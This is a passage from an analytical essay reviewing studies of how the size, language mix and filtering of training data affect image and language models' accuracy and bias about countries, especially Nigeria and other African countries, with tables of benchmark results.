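| Country of a photo, Dollar Street | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Country of a photo, GeoDE | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Name of a landmark | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Name of an object, Dollar Street | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Name of an object, GeoDE | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
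| Name of an object, ImageNet | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |

The first tenfold increase in training data improved every result. The second mainly improved how accurately the models located photos, raising the share of Dollar Street photos that the medium model located correctly from 35.9% to 41.7%.

Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement from 10 to 100 billion examples on culturally diverse tests but not on Western ones. However, the culturally diverse tests include both location tests and object-naming tests. Averaged over the three model sizes, the error fell by 3.6 points on the location tests, 0.7 on ImageNet and 0.2 on naming objects from Dollar Street and GeoDE. The small model got slightly worse at naming GeoDE objects. So the extra images improved the naming of objects from around the world no more than the naming of objects in Western photos.

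Identifying where a photo was taken probably depends on details that differ between countries, such as plug sockets, packaging and roofs, and a larger corpus contains more of them. To recognise a stove, a model can rely on features that most stoves share. The large model also already names 95% of the objects in GeoDE correctly, which leaves little room for improvement. This limit cannot explain the small gain on Dollar Street, where the model gets nearly half wrong. Some of those errors may come from the test, which matches household items only loosely to ImageNet's categories.

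Wang and colleagues also tested their models partway through training. After 3 billion examples, a model using the 10-billion corpus should not yet have repeated any images, so it should do as well as one using the 100-billion corpus. In Telugu, the large model scored 7.9% with the 10-billion corpus and 7.5% with the 100-billion one, and a wide gap opened only after repetition began. But in locating Dollar Street photos, the large model already scored 29.4% with the 10-billion corpus and 35.2% with the 100-billion one. This gap, as big as the one at the end of training, is puzzling because repetition should not yet have begun.

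The small model shows the same pattern, while in the medium model the gap grew from 2.4 to 5.8 points. The two corpora may therefore differ in something besides size, although the paper describes one as a random sample of the other. This makes the Telugu results better evidence than the Dollar Street results for the value of extra images.

The benefits may also disappear when developers build the image model into a larger system. Wang and colleagues connected the image part of their medium-sized models to a language model that describes images and answers questions about them. Average scores in one set-up were 75.1 with 1 billion images, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. None of these tests involved identifying where a photo came from.

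### A larger share for small languages

Images from web pages in Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up only 0.8% of the 100-billion-image corpus. Wang and colleagues upsampled each language to 1%, kept the original mixture as the other 93%, and retrained the medium model.

The table shows how often the model matched images and captions correctly, averaged over these seven languages.

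| Corpus | Original shares | Each language at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| 10 billion | 22.9% | 28.0% |
| 100 billion | 25.0% | 29.9% |

Upsampling the 10-billion-example corpus worked better than making it ten times as large. Other languages did only slightly worse. With the largest corpus, their average fell from 54.6% to 54.3%.

The effect varied between languages. In Swahili, the model found the right caption for 34.2% of images, up from 20.5%. In Hindi, which began with the largest share of the training data among these languages, the figure stayed at 36.5%. Maori began with 0.001%, or about a million examples, so bringing it up to 1% meant repeating each one roughly a thousand times. The model then found the right image for a Maori caption 3.8% of the time, up from 0.4%. As with the Yoruba Wikipedia, repeating the existing material could not make up for having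 so little of it.

Training on more examples in a region's languages did not reliably improve results on photos from that region. With the largest corpus, upsampling reduced the model's error in identifying the country of a GeoDE photo from 57.9% to 53.3%, but slightly increased it on Dollar Street. The model's error in naming objects in African photos rose from 6.6% to 7.5%. Wang and colleagues write that upsampling improved results on culturally diverse tests, but the average across those tests improved with the largest corpus and got slightly worse with the two smaller ones.

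### English-only data and quality filters

Developers of image models have often kept only English captions. To measure the effect, Pouget and colleagues trained small models on 10 billion examples each. Some were trained only on examples with English captions, and others on examples from all languages with the captions translated into English. They repeated each training run three times to tell real differences from chance.

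The model trained on images from all languages identified the country of 26.2% of GeoDE photos, compared with 16.4% for the English-only model. On Dollar Street, the figures were 20.4% and 17.5%. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. But it did better on ImageNet (70.4% against 68.2%), so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the English-only model.

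Training on five parts English data to one part translated global data avoided most of this trade-off. The model scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 46.4% on landmark recognition, where the English-only model scored 43.8%.

In *MetaCLIP 2*, a follow-up at Meta, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) used captions in over 300 languages without translating them. To change the balance of subjects, they listed concepts for each language from sources such as Wikipedia and limited the number of images for the most common ones. If the limit is 170,000 and 17 million captions mention cats, for example, each of those captions has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of being selected for mentioning cats. They kept every image whose caption mentions a rare concept. Smaller languages have their own limits, because a limit suited to English would let common subjects crowd out rare ones.

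On the project's website, Meta (2025) reports that the new model named 69.0% of landmarks, against 52.8% for an English-only model. The new model also trained on 2.3 times as many examples, but that explains little of the gain, because a version trained on the same number as the English-only model already reached 65.8%. Adding other languages lowered a smaller model's ImageNet score from 79.5% to 78.8% but raised the larger model's from 80.5% to 81.3%. Like multilingual text models, image models seem to need more capacity to handle more languages.

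The table compares these changes with the increase from 10 to 100 billion images in Wang and colleagues' large model. The values are percentage-point changes in accuracy.

| Naming test | Ten times as many images, same mixture (Wang and colleagues) | English to all languages, translated (Pouget and colleagues) | English to all languages, untranslated (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | +1.3 | +5.6 | +16.2 |
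| Objects, Dollar Street | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Objects, GeoDE | +0.1 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects, ImageNet | +0.7 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

The models differ in size and training, so small differences between columns mean little. But for landmarks, changing the mixture of training data helped much more than adding data of the same kind. Results for everyday objects improved little in all three studies.

Quality filters can undo some of the benefit. A common method uses CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image model, to score how well each caption fits its image, and discards low-scoring pairs. Wang and colleagues used it to select 5 billion English examples and compared them with 5 billion English examples chosen at random. After training on 30 billion examples, the medium model with filtered data did slightly better on ImageNet (76.1% against 75.7%) but located only 17.2% of Dollar Street photos, against 27.5%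 with the random selection.

The filtered model was worse at identifying locations at every stage tested, and its disadvantage on Dollar Street grew from 4 points to 10 during training. The paper states that this problem remains at 100 billion examples, but all the filtered corpora in its published results have 5 billion examples.

CLIP learned from English captions, so it may favour familiar Western scenes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a filter the researchers trained on unfiltered web data reduced the Dollar Street result even further, to 12.2%. Filters might also reject captions that say where a photo comes from instead of what is in it, but the study did not examine this.

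Chuang and colleagues draw a different lesson from the 100-billion-example study, whose mixed results on English tests they see as a sign that enlarging an uncurated corpus is difficult. Their method removes the language filter but still discards captions that mention none of the listed concepts.

### Smaller error gaps, but unchanged gender bias

Wang and colleagues report that the largest corpus narrowed gaps in accuracy between groups. As the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion images, the gap between the regions with the highest and lowest accuracy in naming GeoDE objects fell from 5.5 to 4.4 points in the small model, from 4.0 to 2.8 in the medium one and from 3.0 to 2.7 in the large one. In the small and large models, part of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on European photos.

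The gap between rich and poor households on Dollar Street hardly changed. It fell by 0.9 points in the small and large models and rose by 0.6 in the medium one. In the large model it was still 32 points. Pouget and colleagues narrowed a similar gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points by replacing English-only data with translated data from all languages. This again suggests that the mixture of training data can matter more than the amount.

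Two measures of gender bias did not improve with more data. When the models had to label random ImageNet images "Male" or "Female", those trained on 10 billion examples and those trained on 100 billion both chose "Male" about 85% of the time. The models also still linked men and women with different occupations, in pairs such as "secretary" and "manager".

These results can differ because errors and biases depend on different properties of the data. A model makes fewer errors when it sees more varied examples of what it has to recognise. Its preference for one label over another depends largely on how often captions use each word, and with which images. Those proportions are the same in a random sample of 1 billion as in the full 100 billion, so a model trained on the larger corpus learns the same imbalance more accurately.

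Changing the mixture did affect this bias. After Wang and colleagues upsampled the seven small languages, the medium model chose "Male" 3 to 4 points less often with every corpus. The CLIP filter lowered the figure from 81% to 64% at the end of training, although the figure fluctuated widely before then. The same filter worsened the location results, so data that reduces one kind of bias may not also represent more countries well.

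### Captions translated into English

Translation can bring in images that an English-oriented filter would reject. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, started with 128 million captioned images from the web, about a third of which had English captions. They translated all the captions into English, used a model to score how well each one matched its image, and kept the highest-scoring 30%. For comparison, they filtered the images the same way using the original captions. Translation raised the share of selected images whose original captions were not in English from 47% to 60%.

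A small model trained on the translated selection identified GeoDE objects more accurately in every region. The gain averaged 4.2 points and was largest in Africa, at 5.5 points. Both selections had the same number of images, so the gain came from choosing different data, not from adding more.

The size of the gain depends on how strict the filter is. With the best 20% of images instead of 30%, accuracy in the weakest region rose by only 2.1 points, from 68.8% to 70.9%. The gain also required selecting the images again after translation. When the researchers kept the original images and only translated their captions, accuracy in the weakest region fell to 66.8%, probably because of translation errors.

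Captions in other languages can add information about the same image. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) compared captions from seven languages, all translated into English. On average, three captions, each in a different original language, mentioned 46% more distinct objects than three from a single language.

For African photos, however, the choice of images seems to have mattered more than the wording of the captions. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the translated captions in their 30% selection with captions generated by another model. Accuracy in the weakest region fell from 71.8% to 70.3%, still well above the 66.3% from the original selection. The new captions hurt the average score across 38 tests more, and the researchers conclude that more varied images alone may not be enough.

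The reason Africa gained most is unclear. African languages were only a small part of the training data, and translation brought in more captions from European languages than from African ones. Some of the French or Portuguese captions may have belonged to African photos, but the study sorted its data by language, not country. Training on a wider range of kitchens and streets from anywhere may also make a model less dependent on how such places look in the United States.

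### How this compares with multilingual BERT

The 100-billion-example study contradicts a broad claim that more data does not help under-represented groups. It does not directly contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings on mBERT, because the two studies changed and measured different things.

Wang and colleagues increased the number of unique examples tenfold and kept the mixture, the vocabulary and the amount of training the same. Several of these changed at once between BERT and mBERT, which could have hidden any benefit from the extra text.

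The measurements differ even more. Zhou and colleagues examined the embeddings of country names, whereas the location test uses only embeddings of photos. An image model might easily distinguish photos of Ugandan kitchens from photos of Kenyan ones, even if the part that processes captions gives the words "Uganda" and "Kenya" nearly the same embedding. Wang and colleagues also published only overall accuracy for location, so it is unknown whether accuracy improved as much for photos from African countries as for those from Europe.

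These models would be well suited to a repeat of the country-name test. Researchers could put the same names into identical captions and compare the embeddings from models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion examples. They would also need to count how often the training captions mention each country, which only Google can do at present because it has not released the data.

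## What models of 2026 know about African countries

BERT learned from 3.3 billion words, while OLMo-7B, a 2024 model with public training data, learned from a corpus of three trillion tokens. More data alone has not corrected the imbalance between countries in models' knowledge of official statistics. Models trained on this scale know far less about Nigeria's statistics than about the United Kingdom's, although results on other subjects are more mixed.

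### An earlier test with World Bank figures

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 statistics, such as population and unemployment, on about 200 countries. They compared each answer *a* with the World Bank's figure *b*:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

An answer of 20 million when the true figure is 25 million has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.32 for North America, 0.32 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. Every model did better on some regions than on others.

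Some of the difference comes from how models fill in missing figures. Nearly everyone in rich countries has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" for all of them without information about any particular country. The prompt also contained a sample answer about Switzerland. Replacing Switzerland with Mali lowered the open models' error from 0.52 to 0.47 for sub-Saharan Africa and raised it from 0.35 to 0.38 for North America, which nearly halved the gap. A model that lacks a figure apparently gives one close to the example, much as BERT defaulted to a few countries.

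### The same questions about three countries

A model can get a Nigerian statistic wrong because it never learned the figure, or because it can give the figure in English but not when asked in Yoruba. Afolabi and colleagues designed their test to separate these two problems. Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and translated them into English. The researchers asked each question in all five languages about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, for a total of 1,500 questions per model.

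The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight models.

| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, the models' accuracy is about 30 points lower on the Nigerian questions than on the British and American ones. Asking the Nigerian questions in Yoruba instead lowers accuracy by another 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than three times as much as language. However, switching to Yoruba lowers accuracy by 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions, where accuracy starts higher and can fall further.

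In every language, the models answered 2.3 to 2.6 times as many questions correctly about the United Kingdom and the United States as about Nigeria. Switching from English to Yoruba reduced correct answers by 44% to 47% for each country, while switching from the other two countries to Nigeria reduced them by about 60%. Measured by these proportions, missing knowledge is still a larger problem than the change of language, but by a much smaller margin than three to one.

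The researchers also asked the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages and requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points in each language, so the models' difficulty is not in writing answers in those languages. The same models got 20% right when the question was in English and 11% when it was in Yoruba, so they evidently know some facts that they fail to recall when asked in Yoruba. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba does not know it.

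### Do stronger models know more about Nigeria?

The next table gives each model's accuracy on the Nigerian questions.

| Model | Parameters | English | Average of four Nigerian languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Undisclosed | 29% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 | Undisclosed | 28% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Undisclosed | 28% | 24% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 18% | 9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 17% | 6% |
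| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 15% | 11% |
| N-ATLaS | 8 billion | 15% | 9% |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 8 billion | 11% | 5% |

The highest score on the questions about Nigeria in any language was 31%, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo. Stronger models clearly did better, although Afolabi and colleagues write that scale does not help. In English, the top three models averaged 28% on Nigeria, while the other five averaged 15%. On the British and American questions, the top three scored between 66% and 79%, and given the averages for all eight models, the other five must have averaged between 32% and 40%.

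Stronger models know more about Nigeria, but their lead in points is larger on Britain and America. The top three led the rest by 13 points on Nigeria and by at least 26 on the other two countries. They were 1.9 times as accurate as the rest on Nigeria and 1.7 to 2.5 times as accurate on the other two.

These results cannot show whether size is the reason. The developers of the top three do not disclose their models' sizes, and all eight models differ in training text and methods. Mistral Large 3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as N-ATLaS, yet it answered only two more of the 100 English questions correctly.

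*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, and scored the answers for completeness and accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, scores rose from 5 with 4 billion parameters to 15 with 27 billion and 25 with 397 billion. Larger models evidently retain more facts, but 78% of the questions centre on the United States, so the overall scores could rise without much improvement on Africa. The models were weakest on African and Asian content and strongest on content from the Americas.

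N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1 are versions of Llama 3 that developers trained further on African languages. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the models' low scores that adapting a model to Nigerian languages does not teach it facts about Nigeria. But they did not test the original Llama 3, so it is unknown how much the adaptation added. It may have helped N-ATLaS, which did as well in the four Nigerian languages as Qwen3, a model almost thirty times its size. The extra training for N-ATLaS included about 200,000 examples of instructions and responses in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Such examples mainly teach a model how to respond, and many may contain no facts about Nigeria.

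Nobody appears to have published results on these questions for newer models, so the 31% ceiling may already be out of date.

### What the Nigerian questions measure

The answers to 81 of the 100 questions about Nigeria come from one source, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, whose final report appeared in 2025. Accuracy on these 81 questions was 8.6% across all models and languages. Eleven other questions are about the statistical system itself, such as what the abbreviation TFR (total fertility rate) stands for, and the models got 59.8% of them right. These eleven questions account for more than two-fifths of all correct answers about Nigeria. Accuracy on the other 89 was only about 10%.

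The test therefore largely measures whether models have learned the contents of a single recent report. Models that finished training before it came out could not have learned its figures. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because accuracy was also low, at 9.2%, on questions about the 2006 census. But the test had only three such questions, and 9.2% represents 11 correct answers out of 120. One of the three questions asks how many population classifications the census used, an obscure detail for a census of any year.

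An AI research assistant looked up the British and American answers in official sources, and the Nigerian team checked and corrected them. These answers come from more sources than the Nigerian ones, including five from British legislation. Where a question made little sense for another country, the researchers used a local equivalent, which might be easier. Breaking down the British and American results by type of question would show whether the three sets are equally hard.

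Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, judged all the answers, including its own. It had the correct answers in front of it, which limited how much it could favour its own, but its instructions were to accept numbers that were "very close", without defining the phrase. No person or second model checked its verdicts. Uneven marking could change the ranking of models that are a few points apart, but it is unlikely to produce a 30-point gap between countries.

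Asking the same questions about every country is still better than comparing scores on unrelated questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that two small models, Velvet-14B and Apertus-8B, got 66% and 68% of African trivia questions right but only 59% of European ones. There were 341 African questions and 4,288 European ones, and the European set may have included more obscure facts.

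### Fifty-four countries

Afolabi and colleagues tested whether Nigeria is typical by giving Claude Opus 5 between 118 and 125 questions in English about each of the 54 African countries. The model answered 96% correctly on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. The culture and politics scores are each based on only about a dozen questions per country, on well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks.

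Language models do poorly on numerical questions about all regions. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on counties in the United States in which models scored 56.8% on narrative questions and less than 15.5% on numerical ones. Much of the gap between cultural and statistical questions would therefore probably appear for European countries too, but the researchers did not build a test set for those countries.

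Overall accuracy ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco. It was higher for Uganda (54%) and Guinea (53%) than for South Africa (47%) and Nigeria (36%), although English text almost certainly mentions Nigeria far more often than Guinea. Chance could move each figure by almost nine points in either direction. Even so, the ranking suggests that a country's total number of mentions is a poor predictor of how accurately models recall its statistics.

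### Is language the larger obstacle?

In *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about language. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about pictures from 12 countries, in their own language and in English. The researchers compared models' results on these questions with their results on two existing tests that require little knowledge of African culture. The table shows accuracy on the four-option cultural questions and on one of the comparison tests, which covers general knowledge.

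| Model | Culture, English | Culture, African languages | General, English | General, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 76% | 94% | 83% |
| Gemma 3n, 4 billion | 55% | 41% | 62% | 38% |
| Gemma 3n, 2 billion | 52% | 40% | 54% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni, 7 billion | 50% | 31% | 74% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni, 3 billion | 51% | 31% | 66% | 35% |

Switching from English to an African language lowered models' accuracy by 11 to 47 points on the two comparison tests and by 2 to 20 points on the cultural questions. Both ranges measure the effect of changing the language, but Tonja and colleagues treat the first as a gap in language understanding and the second as a gap in cultural knowledge, and conclude that language is the main limitation. To measure a gap in cultural knowledge, they would have to compare accuracy on questions about African cultures with accuracy on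 equally hard questions about other cultures, all in English.

Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in subject. They argue that models largely know everyday African culture, so only the language of the question can still cause errors there, whereas models lack the statistics in every language. Tonja and colleagues' results do not support this. Without four answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 38% of the cultural questions correctly in English, and the smaller models between 9% and 24%. Claude Opus 5 probably scored 96% on culture because its questions were easier, although it is also a newer model and did not have to interpret pictures.

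The two studies agree more closely on how the effect of language varies between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2 points on the cultural questions in African languages, and GPT-5.6 lost 1 point on the Nigerian statistics. Weaker models lost much more. The strongest models' remaining errors in these tests are mostly ones they also make in English. For such models, a lack of text in small languages may therefore be less of an obstacle than a lack of text about particular subjects.

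### From training text to dinner

When a model's corpus is public, researchers can directly examine how training text relates to the model's cultural knowledge. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* did this with OLMo-7B and 110 cultures. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour of a given culture was probably eating or wearing, 300 times per culture and topic. The researchers then searched the corpus for documents that linked each dish or garment to that culture. If the link was much stronger for one culture than for the others, they counted the item as memorised for that culture.

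The more documents mentioned a culture, the more items the model had memorised for it. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. This correlation is partly built into the method, since an item counts as memorised only if enough documents link it to the culture. For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model had not memorised any garments.

Generic items such as chicken or T-shirts made up 79% of the model's food answers and 91% of its clothing answers. The model also assigned items from often-mentioned cultures to other cultures, for example by describing South Koreans as wearing kimonos. Adding documents about a rarely mentioned culture might therefore not be enough if the model still tends to produce common words.

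Nigeria and Morocco were among the five cultures with the most memorised foods. OLMo-7B was not tested on the statistics, but the contrast suggests that a corpus can contain a lot about a country's cooking and little about its birth rate, a difference that counting mentions of "Nigeria" would not reveal.

Afolabi and colleagues argue that a country's online prominence cannot explain the low scores on Nigeria. The United States is far more prominent than the United Kingdom, yet the models did equally well on both. That comparison is weak evidence, because extra mentions may make little difference once a country is mentioned as often as the United Kingdom.

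### Looking up the figures or training on them

Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the problem is the format of Nigerian statistics. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, and models learn mostly from prose. Journalists and encyclopedia editors presumably repeat British figures in sentences far more often than Nigerian ones.

This is plausible but untested. The statistics in the 54-country set came from online databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys programme, so they are available outside PDF files, yet Claude Opus 5 got only about a quarter of them right. Tables may be hard to learn from in any format. The questions in *ListQA* came from Wikipedia tables on popular topics, and the best model without extended reasoning scored only 36.5.

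The researchers also propose two conflicting remedies, neither of which they tested. In their analysis they recommend retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, "rather than more pretraining", but in their conclusion they call for developers to add African statistics to training corpora.

Some evidence suggests that retrieval helps. Moayeri and colleagues tested a model from Cohere with and without web search. Search reduced its average error from 0.42 to 0.23, and the gap between the income groups with the highest and lowest error fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This is the largest reduction in inequality among the results here, and it required no additional training text. But they tested search with only one model, and the World Bank publishes the figures they used for nearly every country in one place, while many local facts would be harder to find.

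Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran skipped the search step and gave nine models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. Scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, went from 16 to 81, while a model with 3 billion went from 3 to only 38, so the benefit of retrieval also depends on how well a model uses the page. These are best-case results, since in practice the page must exist and the system must find it.

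Retrieval can also provide a source that users can check. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. About a third reported problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, and 92% of those users checked what the AI told them, compared with 81% of the others.

Looking figures up works well for statistics that change with every survey. Training on them is also difficult because a model may learn nothing from facts that make up too small a share of its text, as the experiments with invented biographies showed. Adding each table once to a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably achieve little. Training could be more useful for background knowledge, such as how Nigerian health services work, which a model needs to interpret the figures it looks up.

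In *Africa-Papers*, Owusu (2026) has assembled text that could serve this purpose. The collection contains 844,807 academic papers with 10.15 billion tokens, and about 198,000 of the papers are on medicine and public health. The conversion from PDF keeps tables as text, which would help if format is the obstacle. However, much of the collection consists of papers on any subject by researchers at African institutions. About 27,000 papers are in physics, mathematics and related fields, and many of these may contain nothing about any African country.

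Owusu outlines plans for continued pre-training of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 but reports no results. In a corpus of three trillion tokens, the papers would make up only 0.3%. If developers trained a finished model on them alone, it might start to favour African answers even to questions about other places, as BERT favoured the chosen names after the twenty-country experiment. A useful trial would be to train one copy of a model on these papers and another on the same amount of academic text from elsewhere, each mixed with general text. Testing both copies on Nigerian, British and American statistics would show whether any gain was specific to Nigeria.

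## The argument that every corpus has its own distortions

Zhou and colleagues ended their 2021 paper with a claim that goes well beyond multilingual BERT. They argued that no corpus gives a neutral picture of the world, so new training data brings new distortions. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. Text depicts the world and is not the world itself.
2. Every corpus mentions some things more often than others.
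3. A word's frequency affects how a model represents it.
4. Even a corpus that covered every topic equally often and without slant would cause a distortion, because some relationships would come out the same.
5. Therefore no corpus is neutral, and no set of distortions is ideal.

### How well the steps hold up

A corpus can mislead because text only depicts the world, but it does not have to. For example, the sentence "Accra is the capital of Ghana" is accurate.

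Some words will always be more frequent than others, since no readable English text uses "Togo" as often as "the". Researchers can still even out the frequencies of a chosen set of words, as Chan and colleagues did with country names. This changed what the text was about, which supports the idea that removing one imbalance creates others. But it also helped the models learn sooner which of two countries is larger, so the new mixture was better for that purpose.

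Frequency does affect representation, though how much depends on the measure. It explained only 8% of the variance in how similar BERT's embedding of a country's name is to those of other countries. Zhou and colleagues found a stronger link with how often BERT guesses a country, a correlation of 0.64. (The text of their 2022 paper gives this figure for frequency, while a chart gives it for GDP.)

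The claim about a perfectly even corpus is the weakest step in the argument. Equal frequencies would make the spread of embeddings more similar from country to country, but they would not make all pairs of countries equally similar. In the earlier formula, the average similarity of two names is the cosine of their mean embeddings multiplied by a factor for how tightly each name's embeddings cluster. If that factor were 0.65 for every pair, two countries whose means have a cosine of 0.8 would score 0.52, and two with a cosine of 0.6 would score 0.39. That difference would come from the content of the text about the countries.

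A simpler reason no corpus can be neutral is that two reasonable standards of neutrality conflict. A corpus could mention every country equally often or in proportion to its population, but not both. If Luxembourg and China had the same number of mentions, Luxembourg would have about 2,000 times as many per inhabitant.

### Imperfect corpora can still be compared

Even if every corpus has distortions, some may be more distorted than others. Similarly, no flat map can preserve both the areas and the angles of a globe, but some maps are better than others for a given purpose. The Mercator projection makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is really 14 times larger. An equal-area map distorts their shapes but gets their relative sizes right, so only the equal-area map is suitable for comparing areas.

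The same applies to corpora. Suppose the right shares of mentions for three countries are 50%, 30% and 20%. A corpus with shares of 60%, 25% and 15% is closer for every country than one with 80%, 15% and 5%, though neither is right. A third corpus, with 50%, 45% and 5%, is exact for the first country but further off than the first corpus for the other two. Choosing between the first and third corpora requires judging which errors matter more.

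In comparing BERT and mBERT, Zhou and colleagues assumed that one model can be less unequal than another. They doubted that adding data would reduce the inequality, but did not conclude that trying to reduce it is pointless.

### What would count as a correct similarity?

Calling a similarity distorted requires a correct value to compare it with. For ordinary words, Zhou and colleagues used the average of ten people's ratings. A correct value is difficult to define for places, as the opening example in their 2022 paper shows. Brooklyn and Queens seem very different to a New Yorker but much alike to someone from Seattle. Ugandans and Kenyans would probably rate their two countries as less alike than Canadians would. An average over all three groups would depend on how many of each took part.

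Objective features also do not settle how similar two countries are. Uganda and Kenya are neighbours with similar wildlife, so they are close substitutes for someone planning a safari, but they are very different for a shipping company because Kenya has a seaport and Uganda has no coast.

A standard tied to a task avoids much of this problem. If a search tool returns a page on Kenyan tax law for a question about Ugandan tax law, that is an error regardless of how similar the two countries are overall. Researchers could count such errors for each country.

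*Five views on the foundations of data science* describes a more general objection by Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits training data. Birhane argues that talk of "fixing" bias assumes one correct answer, when every choice, including leaving the data alone, reflects someone's values. This objection is convincing for judgments of how similar countries are, but much less so for facts. Nigeria's fertility rate does not depend on the reader's point of view, and a model that gets it wrong more often than it gets Britain's wrong is defective by any reasonable standard.

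One possible standard for the data itself is how common things are in the real world. In *Where Do Images Come From*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) compared image captions with statistics such as each country's number of households, cars and islands. They called a country under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real share, and over-represented if it was more than one and a half times that share. In Re-LAION2B-en, a large collection of images with English captions, 34% of countries were under-represented and 32% over-represented, averaged over eight subjects.

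These figures depend heavily on which statistic is used as the standard. For jewellery, the standard was a country's exports, and 71% of countries were over-represented, presumably because a few countries export most of the world's jewellery. For mountains, the standard was average elevation, which is a poor guide to how many mountains a large country has. Even so, the United States was consistently over-represented across subjects, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

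### Do different corpora favour the same countries?

Combining several corpora would partly cancel out their distortions if each favoured different countries, but would not help much if they all favoured the same ones. In that case, developers would at least know which countries need more text. Researchers have recently counted how often different countries appear in several collections of captioned images.

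Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, searched the captions of 400 million web images for country names and adjectives, such as "France" or "French". China came first with 1.78 million captions, ahead of France (1.71 million), the United States (1.67 million) and India (1.59 million). Among images that show people, the United States came first with 603,457, only about 1,500 more than India, and China dropped to fourth. Only 24% of the images for China show a person, compared with 36% for the United States, perhaps because many of the captions describe products. The method also misses captions that name only a city or state. That probably lowers the American total more than most, since a caption for a photo of Chicago rarely adds the country.

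Basu and colleagues also counted those captions. They selected captions that mention any of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and beaches, and used Google's Gemini model to work out the country from any place named. On 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand, this method found 93% of the countries, while a simple search for place names found 28%.

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched five collections for a list of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities. Basu and colleagues also studied two of these collections, so the two studies' results for them can be compared directly.

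| Collection | How countries were identified | Most mentioned | Correlation with GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Country names and adjectives | China, France | Not reported |
| Re-LAION2B-en | Gemini | United States, United Kingdom | 0.84 |
| DataComp1B | Gemini | United States, United Kingdom | 0.81 |
| DataComp1B | Word list | United States | 0.79 |
| CC12M | Gemini | United States, United Kingdom | 0.82 |
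| CC12M | Word list | Iceland, United States | 0.77 |
| WIT (English Wikipedia) | Word list | United States | 0.82 |
| COYO-700M | Word list | United States | 0.78 |
| RedCaps (Reddit) | Word list | United States | 0.74 |

Iceland's first place in CC12M is probably an error, since it does not appear when Gemini identifies the countries in the same collection. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest repeated content as a cause. Their word list may also be responsible, because it is case-insensitive and includes country names in German, where Iceland is called "Island". Unless they removed that entry, any English caption about an island would count as a mention of Iceland. But the same error would affect the other four collections, so it may not be the full explanation. The RedCaps ranking is also unreliable because the sample was tiny, with only two captions each for Canada, China, Germany and India.

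The order at the top therefore depends partly on how researchers count. The link with wealth is much more stable. All eight correlations with GDP lie between 0.74 and 0.84, and the correlation for BERT's text corpus was similar (0.82). In the three English collections that Basu and colleagues studied, 12 of the 15 most mentioned countries were the same. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that name a place, compared with 3.8% for Africa and 1.8% for South America. These collections are not fully independent, since several draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But Wikipedia and Reddit are different sources, and they also mention rich countries more often.

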